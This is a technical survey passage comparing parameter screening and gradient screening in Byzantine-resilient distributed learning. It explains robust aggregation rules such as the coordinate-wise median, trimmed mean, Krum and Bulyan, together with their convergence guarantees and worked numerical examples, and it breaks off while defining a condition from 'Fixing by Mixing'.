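# Filtering model parameters versus filtering gradients in Byzantine-resilient distributed learning

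## What the nodes send and what can be filtered

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on data held on several machines, called nodes. The nodes keep their own data and exchange short messages, either because the data would not fit on one machine or because the owners will not hand it over. Byzantine-resilient distributed learning addresses the case where some nodes send false messages, through a fault or on purpose. Most of its methods use a filter, in which a machine compares the messages it receives and drops or scales down those that are far from the others.

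What can be filtered depends on how the machines connect. In the server setting, every node sends gradients to one trusted server, which holds the only authoritative copy of the model. In the peer setting, there is no server, and each node keeps its own copy of the model and sends that copy to its neighbours in a network. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, call the server setting "distributed" and the peer setting "decentralized", and warn that other authors use the two words interchangeably or the other way round.

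### The two updates

Let $M$ be the number of nodes, each with $N$ data samples. The model is a vector $w$ of $d$ parameters, and a loss function $f(w, z)$ gives its error on a data point $z$. The aim is to find the model with the smallest expected loss over the distribution of the data. That distribution is unknown, so each node uses the average loss over its own samples. Let $g_j(w)$ be the gradient of node $j$'s average loss. This gradient is a vector of $d$ slopes that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a short step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

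In round $t$ of the server setting, the server sends its model $w^t$ to all nodes. Each node returns its gradient at $w^t$, often an estimate from a random batch of its samples, and the server takes a step of size $\rho(t)$ against the average:

$$w^{t+1} = w^t - \rho(t)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} g_j(w^t).$$

The standard method in the peer setting is decentralised gradient descent (DGD). Node $j$ receives the models $w_i^t$ of its neighbours, the set $\mathcal{N}_j$, averages them with its own, and then takes a step against its own gradient:

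$$w_j^{t+1} = \alpha_{jj} w_j^t + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_j} \alpha_{ji} w_i^t - \rho(t)\, g_j(w_j^t).$$

The weights $\alpha$ are non-negative and sum to one at each node. The averaging draws the nodes together, while the gradient step moves each node towards a model that suits its own data. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, restate the classical result for the case where all nodes are honest and the losses are convex with bounded gradients. If the network is connected, the weights are suitably balanced, and the step sizes shrink to zero with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, every node converges to the same minimiser of the average loss.

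Only one part of each formula comes from other machines. In the server's update it is the sum of gradients, and in DGD it is the weighted sum of models. Node $j$ computes $g_j(w_j^t)$ itself and sends it to nobody, so no other node can falsify it. The filter therefore goes in a different place. Let $S$ be a screening rule, a function that turns the received vectors into one vector while limiting the influence of false ones. Gradient screening replaces the server's average by $S$:

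$$w^{t+1} = w^t - \rho(t)\, S\big(g_1(w^t), \dots, g_M(w^t)\big),$$

and parameter screening replaces the node's average of models:

$$w_j^{t+1} = S\big(w_j^t, \{w_i^t\}_{i \in \mathcal{N}_j}\big) - \rho(t)\, g_j(w_j^t).$$

The function $S$ can be the same in both cases, but its inputs differ. When a server filters gradients, the honest nodes have all computed theirs at the same point, $w^t$. If these nodes draw their data from the same distribution, their gradients differ only by sampling noise, which larger batches reduce. The models in a network also differ because each has gone through different updates, so the distances between them depend on earlier rounds, including how the filter acted in those rounds.

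### Byzantine nodes

The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about the generals of a Byzantine army, who must agree by messenger whether to attack while some of them are traitors. A Byzantine node may send anything. In *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning*, Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from milder faults, such as a crash, in which a component loses its internal state, or an omission, in which it fails to respond to some inputs. A temporary malfunction can make a node send arbitrary numbers even if no one intends harm.

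Proofs nevertheless assume a worst-case adversary. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) allows the Byzantine nodes to collude and to know the server's screening rule and every vector that the honest nodes propose. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018), the adversary can read all data, code and traffic, but it cannot alter the state of another machine, impersonate an honest worker or delay a message. It can only choose what its own nodes send. Sending nothing does not help it either, because the rounds are synchronous and the server in the scheme of Blanchard and colleagues treats a missing vector as zero.

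The algorithm is given an upper bound $b$ on the number of Byzantine nodes but no other information about the attack, such as which nodes are Byzantine. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) also assume that the Byzantine set stays fixed during training, and show that no algorithm could converge to the optimum in their problem if the set could change every round.

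A Byzantine node in a network can send different models to different neighbours in the same round, which it cannot do when it sends only to a server. Sundaram and Gharesifard call a node "Byzantine" only if it has this ability, and "malicious" if it must broadcast one value to all its neighbours. This report uses "Byzantine" for both. Sundaram and Gharesifard also distinguish a limit on the number of Byzantine nodes in the whole network from a limit on the number among each honest node's neighbours.

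### How one node defeats each update

Suppose the honest gradients in a round sum to $G$, and an attacker who controls one of the $M$ nodes wants the server to follow some other vector $g'$. The attacker's node sends $Mg' - G$. The server adds this to $G$, divides by $M$, and gets exactly $g'$. For example, if four honest gradients sum to (4.2, 4.05), a fifth node can send (−9.2, −9.05) to make the average (−1, −1), which is roughly the reverse of the honest direction.

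Unequal weights do not protect against a Byzantine node. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single Byzantine node can dictate the result of any linear combination with non-zero weights, because it can work out the contribution it needs to make and divide that by its own weight. The server could set that weight to zero, but it would have to know which node to exclude. Yang and colleagues point out that the false message grows with $M$, and a very large gradient is easy to notice. More careful attackers keep their vectors closer to the honest ones.

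Against DGD the attacker needs no arithmetic and no knowledge of the other nodes. The Byzantine node sends one fixed model $w'$ in every round, a strategy that Yang and colleagues call "lazy". To see why it works, take a single honest node that gives weight one half to its own model and one half to the Byzantine one. Its difference from the false model, $e^t = w^t - w'$, obeys

$$e^{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^t - \rho(t)\, g(w^t).$$

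Every round halves the difference between the honest node's model and $w'$, and only the gradient step can restore some of it. If gradients are bounded and the step size goes to zero, the gradient step also shrinks to zero, and the honest node's model converges to $w'$. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove the general version for one-parameter models. All honest nodes converge to the Byzantine node's fixed value if its influence can reach each of them, directly or through other nodes. Yang and colleagues add that the honest nodes do not reach agreement when two Byzantine nodes hold different fixed models.

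The value $w'$ can look ordinary, but it never changes, and a monitor might catch that. Sundaram and Gharesifard show that an attacker can also act in a way that other nodes cannot detect. The attacker invents a loss function for the node, chosen so that the minimiser of the average loss over all nodes lies wherever the attacker likes, and then lets the node follow the algorithm exactly. Other nodes cannot distinguish it from an honest node with unusual data. So if the local losses can be any convex functions with bounded slopes, a method that always finds the exact optimum when all nodes are honest will also let a single attacker bring the honest nodes to any point it chooses. Filtering gives up the guarantee of an exact optimum to limit the attacker's influence.

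### The screening rules

Each rule below takes vectors $x_1, \dots, x_M$, of which at most $b$ are false. When a node in a network applies a rule, $M$ is the number of vectors it has, including its own.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines the two simplest filters. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the received values in each coordinate. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest values in each coordinate and averages the remaining $M - 2b$. Both need $M \geq 2b + 1$. They work because an attacker controls at most $b$ values in each coordinate, so a false value that survives the trimming has an honest value on either side of it. The output can combine coordinates from several nodes, so it may not equal any vector that a node sent.

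The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the vectors,

$$\arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^{M} \lVert v - x_i \rVert.$$

The formula uses unsquared distances; squaring them would give the ordinary mean. Computing the point exactly is difficult in high dimensions, so implementations approximate it or use the medoid, the received vector with the smallest sum of distances to the others.

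Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, also returns one of the received vectors. It scores each vector $x_i$ by the sum of squared distances to its $M - b - 2$ nearest other vectors and picks the vector with the lowest score. Ties go to the node with the smaller identifier. Krum requires $M \geq 2b + 3$. It counts only near neighbours to guard against collusion. If the score counted all distances, some Byzantine nodes could send faraway vectors to shift the mean of all the vectors, while another sent that mean itself. The server would choose it because the mean has the smallest possible sum of squared distances. Definitions of Krum vary slightly; the version in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) leaves out the $b$ farthest vectors instead of the original $b + 1$.

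Bulyan, from El Mhamdi and colleagues, addresses a weakness of distance-based rules. Honest gradients differ slightly in every coordinate, and over $d$ coordinates these differences add up to a distance of order $\sqrt{d}$. A false vector can differ by that whole distance in a single coordinate and still be about as close to the honest gradients as they are to each other. Bulyan first applies Krum or a similar rule repeatedly, each time moving the chosen vector into a selection, until the selection holds $M - 2b$ vectors. Then, in each coordinate, it averages the $M - 4b$ selected values nearest to their median. This requires at least $4b + 3$ vectors.

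Centred clipping, from Karimireddy and colleagues, excludes nobody. It starts from a reference point $v$, shortens every difference $x_i - v$ to a maximum length $\tau$, and adds the average of the shortened differences to $v$:

$$v + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v \rVert}\right).$$

The server can repeat the step, using the result as the new reference point. By default it starts from the previous round's aggregate, so this rule, unlike the others, uses information from earlier rounds. A false vector of any size can add a term of length at most $\tau / M$ to a single step. The formula does not contain $b$, but it needs a sensible $v$ and $\tau$.

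### Five vectors, one of them false

Let $M = 5$ and $b = 1$. The four honest nodes send (1, 1), (1.2, 0.9), (0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.05), whose average is about (1.05, 1.01). The Byzantine node sends (10, −10).

| Rule | Output | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (2.84, −1.19) | 2.84 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1.1, 1.0) | 0.05 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | (1.1, 0.98) | 0.06 |
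| Krum | (1, 1) | 0.05 |
| Centred clipping, $v$ = (1, 1), $\tau$ = 0.5 | (1.10, 0.93) | 0.10 |

If the vectors are gradients, the mean has the wrong sign in its second coordinate, so the server's step would raise that parameter when all four honest nodes would lower it. The trimmed mean sorts the first coordinates (0.9, 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 10), drops the smallest and largest, and averages the rest to get 1.1. Krum scores each vector using its $5 - 1 - 2 = 2$ nearest neighbours. The vector (1, 1) has the lowest and therefore best score, 0.0125 + 0.02 = 0.0325. The next best, (1.1, 1.05), scores 0.045, and the false vector scores almost 400.

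The medoid would return (1.1, 1.05) instead. Among the honest vectors alone, (1, 1) has the smaller sum of distances, but (1.1, 1.05) is slightly nearer to (10, −10), which gives it the smaller sum over all the vectors. Bulyan cannot run here because it needs seven vectors when $b = 1$.

These rules can also fail without an attack. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of an odd number of honest nodes, each holding +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median, Krum and Bulyan all return +1 or −1, however many nodes there are. Rules that look for a central value rely on many of the values lying near the center.

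### Convergence and consensus

The server setting has one authoritative model, $w^t$, so a proof only has to show that this model becomes good. Depending on the loss, this may mean coming within a stated distance of the minimiser, or only reaching a region where the gradient is small. Resisting the attack is not enough. A server that always outputs zero has learned nothing, even though, as Yin and colleagues remark, no Byzantine node can affect it.

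In the peer setting, each honest node has its own model, so a proof must also establish consensus, meaning that the distance between any two honest models goes to zero. Neither property implies the other. The lazy attack produces perfect consensus on a worthless model. The attacker can't affect nodes that ignore every message and train alone, and each may learn a decent model from its $N$ samples, but their models generally differ and they gain nothing from one another's data.

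Nodes can even reach consensus without converging. Sundaram and Gharesifard describe honest nodes whose averaging weights switch between two patterns, each of which lasts for a long time. The nodes' estimates stay close together but move from one minimiser to another and back. This is a real possibility under a filter, because the neighbours whose values pass the filter change from round to round, which changes the effective weights.

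To test consensus with the same example, suppose the four honest vectors are the models of four honest nodes in a network where every node hears every other. The two farthest apart are 0.36 from each other. The Byzantine node sends (0.9, 1.1), a copy of an honest model, to one honest node and (1.15, 0.95) to another. If the nodes use Krum, the first takes (0.9, 1.1) and the second (1.15, 0.95), so they end up 0.29 apart. If they use the coordinate-wise median, they get (1.0, 1.05) and (1.1, 1.0), which are 0.11 apart. If these outputs were gradients at a server, all of them would be acceptable, since each lies within 0.2 of the honest average. Among peers, however, the attacker has used Krum to keep two honest nodes nearly as far apart as the most distant pair was before.

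One round with five nodes doesn't prove a general result, but the difficulty it illustrates has shaped the field. In 2019, Yang and colleagues wrote that work on the peer setting had used only the trimmed mean, mainly because the nodes need to reach consensus. They wrote that median, Krum and Bulyan could be applied to models in practice, but that it was an open problem whether the nodes would then provably agree.

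## Median and trimmed mean of gradients at a trusted server

With a trusted server, the machines do not need to reach consensus. Yin and colleagues analysed a server that filters gradients with the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean. They proved an upper bound on the distance between its model and the best one, and a lower bound on that distance for any method.

### The algorithm and its assumptions

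The algorithm is gradient screening, with each honest node using all $N$ of its samples in every round. The server also keeps its model within a fixed set:

$$w^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal W}\Big(w^t - \rho\, S\big(g_1(w^t), \dots, g_M(w^t)\big)\Big),$$

where $S$ is the median or the trimmed mean. The set $\mathcal W$ of allowed models is convex and has diameter $D$, and $\Pi_{\mathcal W}$ moves a point outside the set to the nearest point in it. The step size $\rho$ stays constant.

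Let $F(w)$ be the expected loss. All $MN$ samples must come independently from one distribution. $F$ must be smooth, meaning that its gradients at any two models differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the models. The main theorems also assume that $F$ is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction at least as much as a parabola with second derivative $\lambda$. $F$ then has a single minimiser $w^*$, where its gradient is zero. The losses on single data points must be smooth but need not be strongly convex.

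The two filters differ in the noise they tolerate. The median requires the gradient on a single data point to have bounded variance and bounded skewness (a ratio based on the third moment). The trimmed mean requires each coordinate of that gradient to be sub-exponential, meaning that the probability of a large deviation falls at least exponentially with its size. This condition is stronger because it bounds every moment.

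Fewer than half the nodes may be Byzantine. To trim, the server must know $b$ or an upper bound on it, and too high a bound discards honest values and weakens the guarantee. The median runs without knowing $b$, but its theorem sets a stricter limit:

$$\frac{b}{M} + \sqrt{\frac{d \log(1 + MN\hat L D)}{M - b}} + \frac{0.4748\,\gamma}{\sqrt N} < \frac12.$$

Here $\hat L$ combines the smoothness constants of the $d$ coordinates, and $\gamma$ is the bound on the skewness. The middle term requires many more nodes than parameters. A model with one parameter needs about 200 nodes if a fifth of them are Byzantine, $N = 2{,}500$, $\hat L D = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, its smallest possible value. The number of nodes needed grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

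The proof requires this condition, but the median can work without it. In a 2018 experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a logistic regression with thousands of parameters on handwritten digits, using 40 nodes. Two nodes computed their gradients from false labels, with each digit $y$ replaced by $9 - y$. Plain averaging reached 88.0% accuracy without the attack and 76.8% with it. Under the attack, the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%.

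### A filtered gradient that is accurate at every model

Honest nodes draw their samples once and use them in every round. After the first round, $w^t$ depends on those samples and on what the Byzantine nodes have sent, so one cannot treat the honest gradients at $w^t$ as fresh random estimates. Yin and colleagues therefore bound the filter's error at every model in $\mathcal W$ simultaneously, so the bound holds at $w^t$ whatever the Byzantine nodes send.

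Take one coordinate at one fixed model, and let $h$ be the true slope of $F$. Suppose that the average of the honest values lies within $a$ of $h$, and that each honest value lies within $r$ of it. The server drops $b$ values at each end and adds up the rest. Compared with $(M - 2b)h$, this sum can be off by at most $Ma$ from the honest values as a whole and $2br$ from the honest values it dropped. Up to $b$ Byzantine values may survive, but they lie between honest ones, so together they add at most $br$. Therefore

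$$|\text{trimmed mean} - h| \le \frac{Ma + 3br}{M - 2b}.$$

For $M = 20$ and $b = 4$ this is $1.67a + r$. Each honest value is an average of $N$ samples, so $r$ is of order $1/\sqrt N$, up to a logarithmic factor. The honest average uses the samples of all the honest nodes, so $a$ is of order $1/\sqrt{MN}$. As long as $b/M$ is bounded away from one half, the error is of order $b/(M\sqrt N) + 1/\sqrt{MN}$.

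Byzantine nodes can change the proportion of values below any point by at most $b/M$, so the median of all the values lies between two quantiles near the middle of the honest ones. Each honest value is an average of $N$ samples, so its distribution is nearly normal, with a standard deviation of order $1/\sqrt N$. Near the centre of a normal distribution, changing the proportion by a small amount $p$ moves the quantile by about $2.5p$ standard deviations. The attack therefore moves the median by an amount of order $b/(M\sqrt N)$. Chance variation among the honest nodes changes the proportion by about $1/\sqrt M$, which moves the median by a further amount of order $1/\sqrt{MN}$.

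The normal approximation also has an error of up to $0.4748\,\gamma/\sqrt N$ in the proportion. Multiplying this error by the standard deviation gives the median's extra term of order $1/N$. The term arises because the server is estimating the mean, and the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean.

To get from one model to all of them, the proof lays a fine grid over $\mathcal W$. The bound must hold at every grid point and in every coordinate, and smoothness covers the models in between. The grid can have $(1 + MN\hat L D)^d$ points, and the logarithm of this number enters the bound. The result is a number $\Delta$ such that, with high probability,

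$$\big\lVert S\big(g_1(w), \dots, g_M(w)\big) - \nabla F(w) \big\rVert \le \Delta \quad \text{for all } w \in \mathcal W.$$

### Gradient descent with a bounded error

The rest of the proof follows the distance from $w^t$ to $w^*$. Projecting onto $\mathcal W$ cannot increase this distance, because $w^*$ lies in $\mathcal W$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert w^{t+1} - w^* \rVert \le \lVert w^t - \rho \nabla F(w^t) - w^* \rVert + \rho \Delta.$$

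The first term on the right is the distance after an exact gradient step. Its square is

$$\lVert w^t - w^* \rVert^2 - 2\rho \langle w^t - w^*, \nabla F(w^t) \rangle + \rho^2 \lVert \nabla F(w^t) \rVert^2.$$

For a smooth and strongly convex $F$, the inner product is at least

$$\frac{L\lambda}{L + \lambda} \lVert w^t - w^* \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{L + \lambda} \lVert \nabla F(w^t) \rVert^2.$$

With $\rho = 1/L$, the terms in the squared gradient then add up to zero or less, and an exact step multiplies the distance by at most $1 - \lambda/(L + \lambda)$. Each round shrinks the distance by this factor and adds at most $\Delta/L$. Over $T$ rounds the additions form a geometric series, and

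$$\lVert w^T - w^* \rVert \le \Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{L + \lambda}\Big)^T \lVert w^0 - w^* \rVert + \frac{2\Delta}{\lambda}.$$

For example, if $L = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, the factor is 10/11, and 50 rounds reduce the initial distance to less than 1% of its value. The model approaches a ball of radius $2\Delta$ around the minimiser and may keep moving inside it, since the attack continues.

The argument assumes only that the error of $S$ is at most $\Delta$. The error may point in the most harmful direction, and the attacker may choose that direction each round based on everything that has happened so far. Yin and colleagues could therefore prove the theorem for the median and extend it to the trimmed mean by substituting a different $\Delta$. Their follow-up, *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019), treats the filter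 as a black box that returns any vector within $\Delta$ of the true gradient. In *Phocas*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) prove a similar theorem for gradients from random batches, with a bound on the expected squared error in place of $\Delta$. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) combines filtered gradients with optimisers other than plain gradient descent, such as the extra-gradient method.

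This reasoning does not carry over directly to parameter screening, because a node that filters models adds the filter's error to the new model at full size, without the step size multiplying it as it does when a server filters gradients. If this error were a fixed $e$ in every round, the same recursion would allow a final distance of order $e/(\rho\lambda)$, which grows as the step size shrinks. A proof for models has to show that the filter's error shrinks as well, for instance because the honest models move closer together.

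For other losses, the same $\Delta$ gives a weaker guarantee. If $F$ is convex but not strongly convex, the gap between its value and the minimum shrinks to an amount proportional to $\Delta$. If $F$ is not convex, the server reaches some model where the true gradient has norm at most $\sqrt2\,\Delta$. That model may be near a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions. Byzantine nodes can hold the model there by reversing the filtered gradient where the true gradient has norm less than $\Delta$.

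The 2019 algorithm of Yin and colleagues moves the model a random distance whenever the filtered gradient is small, then runs gradient descent from there. If the model travels far enough, the server treats this as an escape from a saddle point and continues. If several attempts fail, it stops. The true gradient at the final model has norm at most $4\Delta$, and no algorithm given only gradients with error $\Delta$ can guarantee a norm below $\Delta/2$.

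### The rates and the lower bound

For strongly convex losses, the final distance from $w^*$ is of order

$$\frac{b}{M\sqrt N} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{MN}}$$

with the trimmed mean, and the median adds $1/N$. These expressions leave out logarithms, the dimension and the constants of the loss. With 20 nodes, 4 of them Byzantine, and 2,500 samples per node, the terms are as follows.

| Term | Source of the error | Value |
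|---|---|---|
| $b/(M\sqrt N)$ | false gradients close enough to the honest ones to pass the filter | 0.004 |
| $1/\sqrt{MN}$ | sampling noise in all the data together | 0.0045 |
| $1/N$ (median only) | skewness of the honest gradients | 0.0004 |

A node that trained alone would have an error of order $1/\sqrt N = 0.02$, so cooperation still reduces the error in this example. Increasing the number of nodes to 2,000, with 400 of them Byzantine, lowers the sampling term to 0.00045 but leaves the attack term at 0.004. Reducing the attack term requires more samples per node or a smaller share of Byzantine nodes. The median's extra term is no larger than the sampling term when $N \ge M$, but it dominates when each node has very few samples, and the trimmed mean then has the better guarantee.

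The constants are large, however. For one parameter, with $\hat L D = 1$ and a sub-exponential constant of 1, the leading terms of the trimmed-mean bound on $\Delta$ come to about 0.32, compared with 0.0085 for the sum of the two rates. The rates describe how the error changes with $M$, $N$ and $b$, and should not be used to predict its size.

They also depend on the assumption about tails. Xie and colleagues assume only bounded variance and show that the trimmed mean's expected squared error is at most

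$$\frac{2(b+1)(M-b)}{(M-2b)^2}$$

times the variance of one honest gradient. For 20 nodes and $b = 4$ this factor is 1.11, so the bound does not even show that the filtered gradient is better than a single honest one. For a fixed share of Byzantine nodes, it gives an error of order $\sqrt{b/M}/\sqrt N$, where Yin and colleagues get $b/(M\sqrt N)$.

No algorithm can improve on $b/(M\sqrt N) + 1/\sqrt{MN}$ in general. Yin and colleagues show this for estimating the mean of a normal distribution when each node is Byzantine with probability $\alpha$, the counterpart of $b/M$. They take two distributions whose means are at least $2\alpha\sigma/\sqrt N$ apart, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one sample, but close enough that the data sets of $N$ samples they produce overlap heavily. Whichever distribution is the true one, the Byzantine nodes report data sets that are more typical of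 the other. With the right choice of these data sets, the server receives exactly the same mixture in both cases.

The server cannot determine which mean is correct, even if every node sends all its data. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $N = 2{,}500$, the two means are at least $0.008\sigma$ apart, so any estimate is off by at least $0.004\sigma$ in one of the two cases. The term $1/\sqrt{MN}$ is the usual limit for $MN$ honest samples. The trimmed mean therefore has the best possible rate in $b$, $M$ and $N$, and so does the median if $N$ is at least on the order of $M$.

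All this requires honest nodes to draw from the same distribution. Otherwise their gradients continue to differ however large $N$ becomes, and *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) describes an error that does not vanish.

### The geometric median of group averages

*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) had already proved a rate for a different filter. The server divides the received gradients into groups, averages each group, and takes the geometric median of the averages. A single Byzantine node can corrupt its whole group's average, so there must be more than $2b$ groups. With $M = 20$ and $b = 4$, the server could form ten pairs, at least six of which would contain only honest nodes.

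They also assume strong convexity and also prove closeness to the true gradient at every model. In the notation used here, their error is of order

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{db}{MN}},\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{MN}}\right\}.$$

The factor $\sqrt b$ comes from the grouping. If the number of groups is proportional to $b$, each average covers about $MN/b$ samples, and the geometric median is only guaranteed to be about as accurate as the average of one honest group. Chen and colleagues suspected that a better algorithm or a finer analysis could remove this factor.

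With one parameter and 20 nodes, the trimmed mean of Yin and colleagues has a rate of 0.0085, slightly better than the geometric median's 0.0089. With 2,000 nodes and the same share of Byzantine nodes, the trimmed mean's rate falls to 0.0044, while the geometric median's stays at 0.0089.

Chen and colleagues even let the set of Byzantine nodes change from round to round. This does not contradict the impossibility result of Karimireddy and colleagues, which concerns convergence to the exact optimum, because here the model only has to come within the stated error of the optimum.

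### Dependence on the dimension

The comparison changes when a model has many parameters. If each of $d$ coordinates has an error of the same size, the whole vector's error is $\sqrt d$ times as large. The grid over $\mathcal W$ can add another factor of $\sqrt d$, because the logarithm of the number of grid points is proportional to $d$. In 2019, Yin and colleagues compared the median and trimmed mean with iterative filtering, a method from high-dimensional statistics that repeatedly removes outliers. Their guarantee for iterative filtering requires $b \le M/4$ and gradients with even lighter tails. The last column below gives the rates for $d = 100$, $M = 20$, $b = 4$ and $N = 2{,}500$, without constants or logarithms.

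| Filter | Order of the error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $bd/(M\sqrt N) + d/\sqrt{MN}$ | 0.85 |
| Median | $b\sqrt d/(M\sqrt N) + d/\sqrt{MN} + \sqrt d/N$ | 0.49 |
| Geometric median of groups | $\max\{\sqrt{db/(MN)}, \sqrt{d/(MN)}\}$ | 0.09 |
| Iterative filtering | $\sqrt{b/M}/\sqrt N + \sqrt{d/(MN)}$ | 0.05 |
| Lower bound for any method | $b/(M\sqrt N) + \sqrt{d/(MN)}$ | 0.05 |

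The trimmed mean has the best rate when the dimension is fixed but the worst in this table. These rates are upper bounds, so the ranking reflects what has been proved and may not match performance in practice. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* attributes part of the problem to how proofs measure the disagreement between honest gradients. Measuring it only in the direction where these gradients differ most, instead of adding up the differences in all directions, can improve the error by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

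A different way out is to assume that most parameters are zero. Wang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited*, study linear models in which at most $s$ of the $d$ parameters are non-zero. The first node acts as the server and has $N$ samples of its own. It filters the gradients with the trimmed mean or median as before, but then solves a small optimisation problem instead of taking a gradient step:

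$$w^{t+1} = \arg\min_w \Big\{ F_1(w) - \big\langle g_1(w^t) - G^t,\ w \big\rangle + \eta \lVert w \rVert_1 \Big\}.$$

Here $F_1$ is the average loss on the server's own data, $G^t$ is the filtered gradient, and $\eta$ is the weight of a penalty on the sum of absolute parameter values, which pushes small parameters to zero. Apart from the penalty, the function the server minimises has gradient $G^t$ at the current model, which is computed from all the nodes' gradients, and its curvature comes only from the server's own data.

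For the trimmed mean and a loss that limits the effect of extreme data points, the final error is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{s \log d}{MN}} + \frac{b}{M}\sqrt{\frac{s \log d}{N}}.$$

With $d = 10{,}000$, $s = 5$ and the same 20 nodes, the two terms are 0.030 and 0.027. The general trimmed-mean bound gives 45 and 40, which are too large to guarantee anything. The error of an earlier method for the same problem still grew with $\sqrt d$.

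The improvement requires an initial model that is already sparse and fairly close to the true one. Each round multiplies what remains of the initial error by a factor of order $s \log d/\sqrt N$. Ignoring constants, this factor is 0.92 in this example and would exceed 1 with six non-zero parameters. Wang and colleagues also note that the share of Byzantine nodes is usually unknown in practice, so the server cannot be sure how much to trim. They leave the case where data differ between nodes to future work.

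## Krum and the general condition for filtering gradients

Yin and colleagues could prove rates for the median and trimmed mean because these filters work on one coordinate at a time. Krum compares whole vectors, and its original guarantee is that the server's model eventually reaches a region where the gradient is small. The proof does not show how many rounds this takes.

### What the original proofs establish

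Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest nodes draw fresh samples in every round, so their gradients are independent and correct on average. Let $\nabla F$ be the true gradient at the server's model, and let $s^2$ be the expected squared distance between it and one honest gradient. Blanchard and colleagues call a filter $S$ resilient if, whatever the Byzantine nodes send, its output satisfies

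$$\langle \mathbb{E}\,S,\ \nabla F \rangle \ge (1 - \sin\alpha)\,\lVert \nabla F \rVert^2 > 0$$

for some angle $\alpha$ below 90 degrees. The second, third and fourth moments of the output's length must also stay within bounds set by the honest gradients. The inequality makes the average step go downhill, and the moment bounds prevent rare, very long steps from undoing the progress.

Krum is resilient if $M \ge 2b + 3$ and the noise is small compared with the gradient:

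$$C s < \lVert \nabla F \rVert, \qquad C^2 = 2\left(M - b + \frac{b(M-b-2) + b^2(M-b-1)}{M-2b-2}\right).$$

The difficult case in the proof is when Krum picks a Byzantine vector, which happens only if that vector's score is no higher than the score of any honest vector. An honest vector's score is the sum of the squared distances to its $M - b - 2$ nearest neighbours, which leaves out the other $b + 1$ vectors. At most $b$ of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest and lies at least as far away as every neighbour. Each distance in the score is therefore no larger than some distance between two honest vectors, even if the neighbour is Byzantine. The Byzantine vector that Krum picked has at least $M - 2b - 2$ honest neighbours, and the requirement $M \ge 2b + 3$ ensures that this number is at least one.

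With 20 nodes, 4 of them Byzantine, $C$ is about 9.55. Suppose the noise in the gradient on a single sample is ten times as long as the true gradient. Averaging over a batch of $n$ samples divides the noise by $\sqrt n$, so each node needs a batch of more than 9,120 samples. With 200 nodes, 40 of them Byzantine, each node needs about 474,000 samples, because $C$ grows roughly in proportion to $M$ when the share of Byzantine nodes stays the same.

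If the noise condition holds at every model, and the loss and step sizes satisfy some further assumptions, the true gradient converges to zero with probability one. But the condition fails at a minimum, where the true gradient is zero, unless the noise vanishes there too. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their theorem as showing convergence to a region where $\lVert \nabla F \rVert \le C s$. Inside that region, the Byzantine nodes can exploit the noise to bias Krum's choice.

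Krum also discards the work of all but one node in each round. Blanchard and colleagues propose a variant, $m$-Krum, that runs Krum $m$ times, removes the chosen vector each time and averages the $m$ choices. $m$-Krum has the same guarantee for large enough $M$, provided that $M - m > 2b + 2$.

Bulyan needs $M \ge 4b + 3$, so 20 nodes can include at most 4 Byzantine ones, compared with 8 for Krum, but El Mhamdi and colleagues claim that it reduces the attackers' leeway to order $1/\sqrt d$. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives Bulyan the same noise condition as Krum, with the same $C$, so Bulyan does not tolerate noisier gradients. The version of Bulyan in that paper selects $M - 2b - 2$ vectors instead of the original $M - 2b$, which leaves $2b + 3$ vectors for the last run of Krum, the smallest number Krum can handle. The convergence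 proof of Blanchard and colleagues uses only the resilience property, so it extends to any filter with that property, but it does not give a convergence rate.

### A condition on the filter alone

*Fixing by Mixing* replaces the resilience property with a condition that involves no probabilities. A filter $S$ meets it with coefficient $\kappa$ if, for any $M$ vectors and any set $H$ of $M - b$ of them,

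$$\big\lVert S(x_1, \dots, x_M) - \bar x_H \big\rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \lVert x_i - \bar x_H \rVert^2,$$

where $\bar x_H$ is the average over $H$. In words, the squared distance between the output and the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest vectors. The inequality must hold for every set $H$ because the server does not know which nodes are honest.

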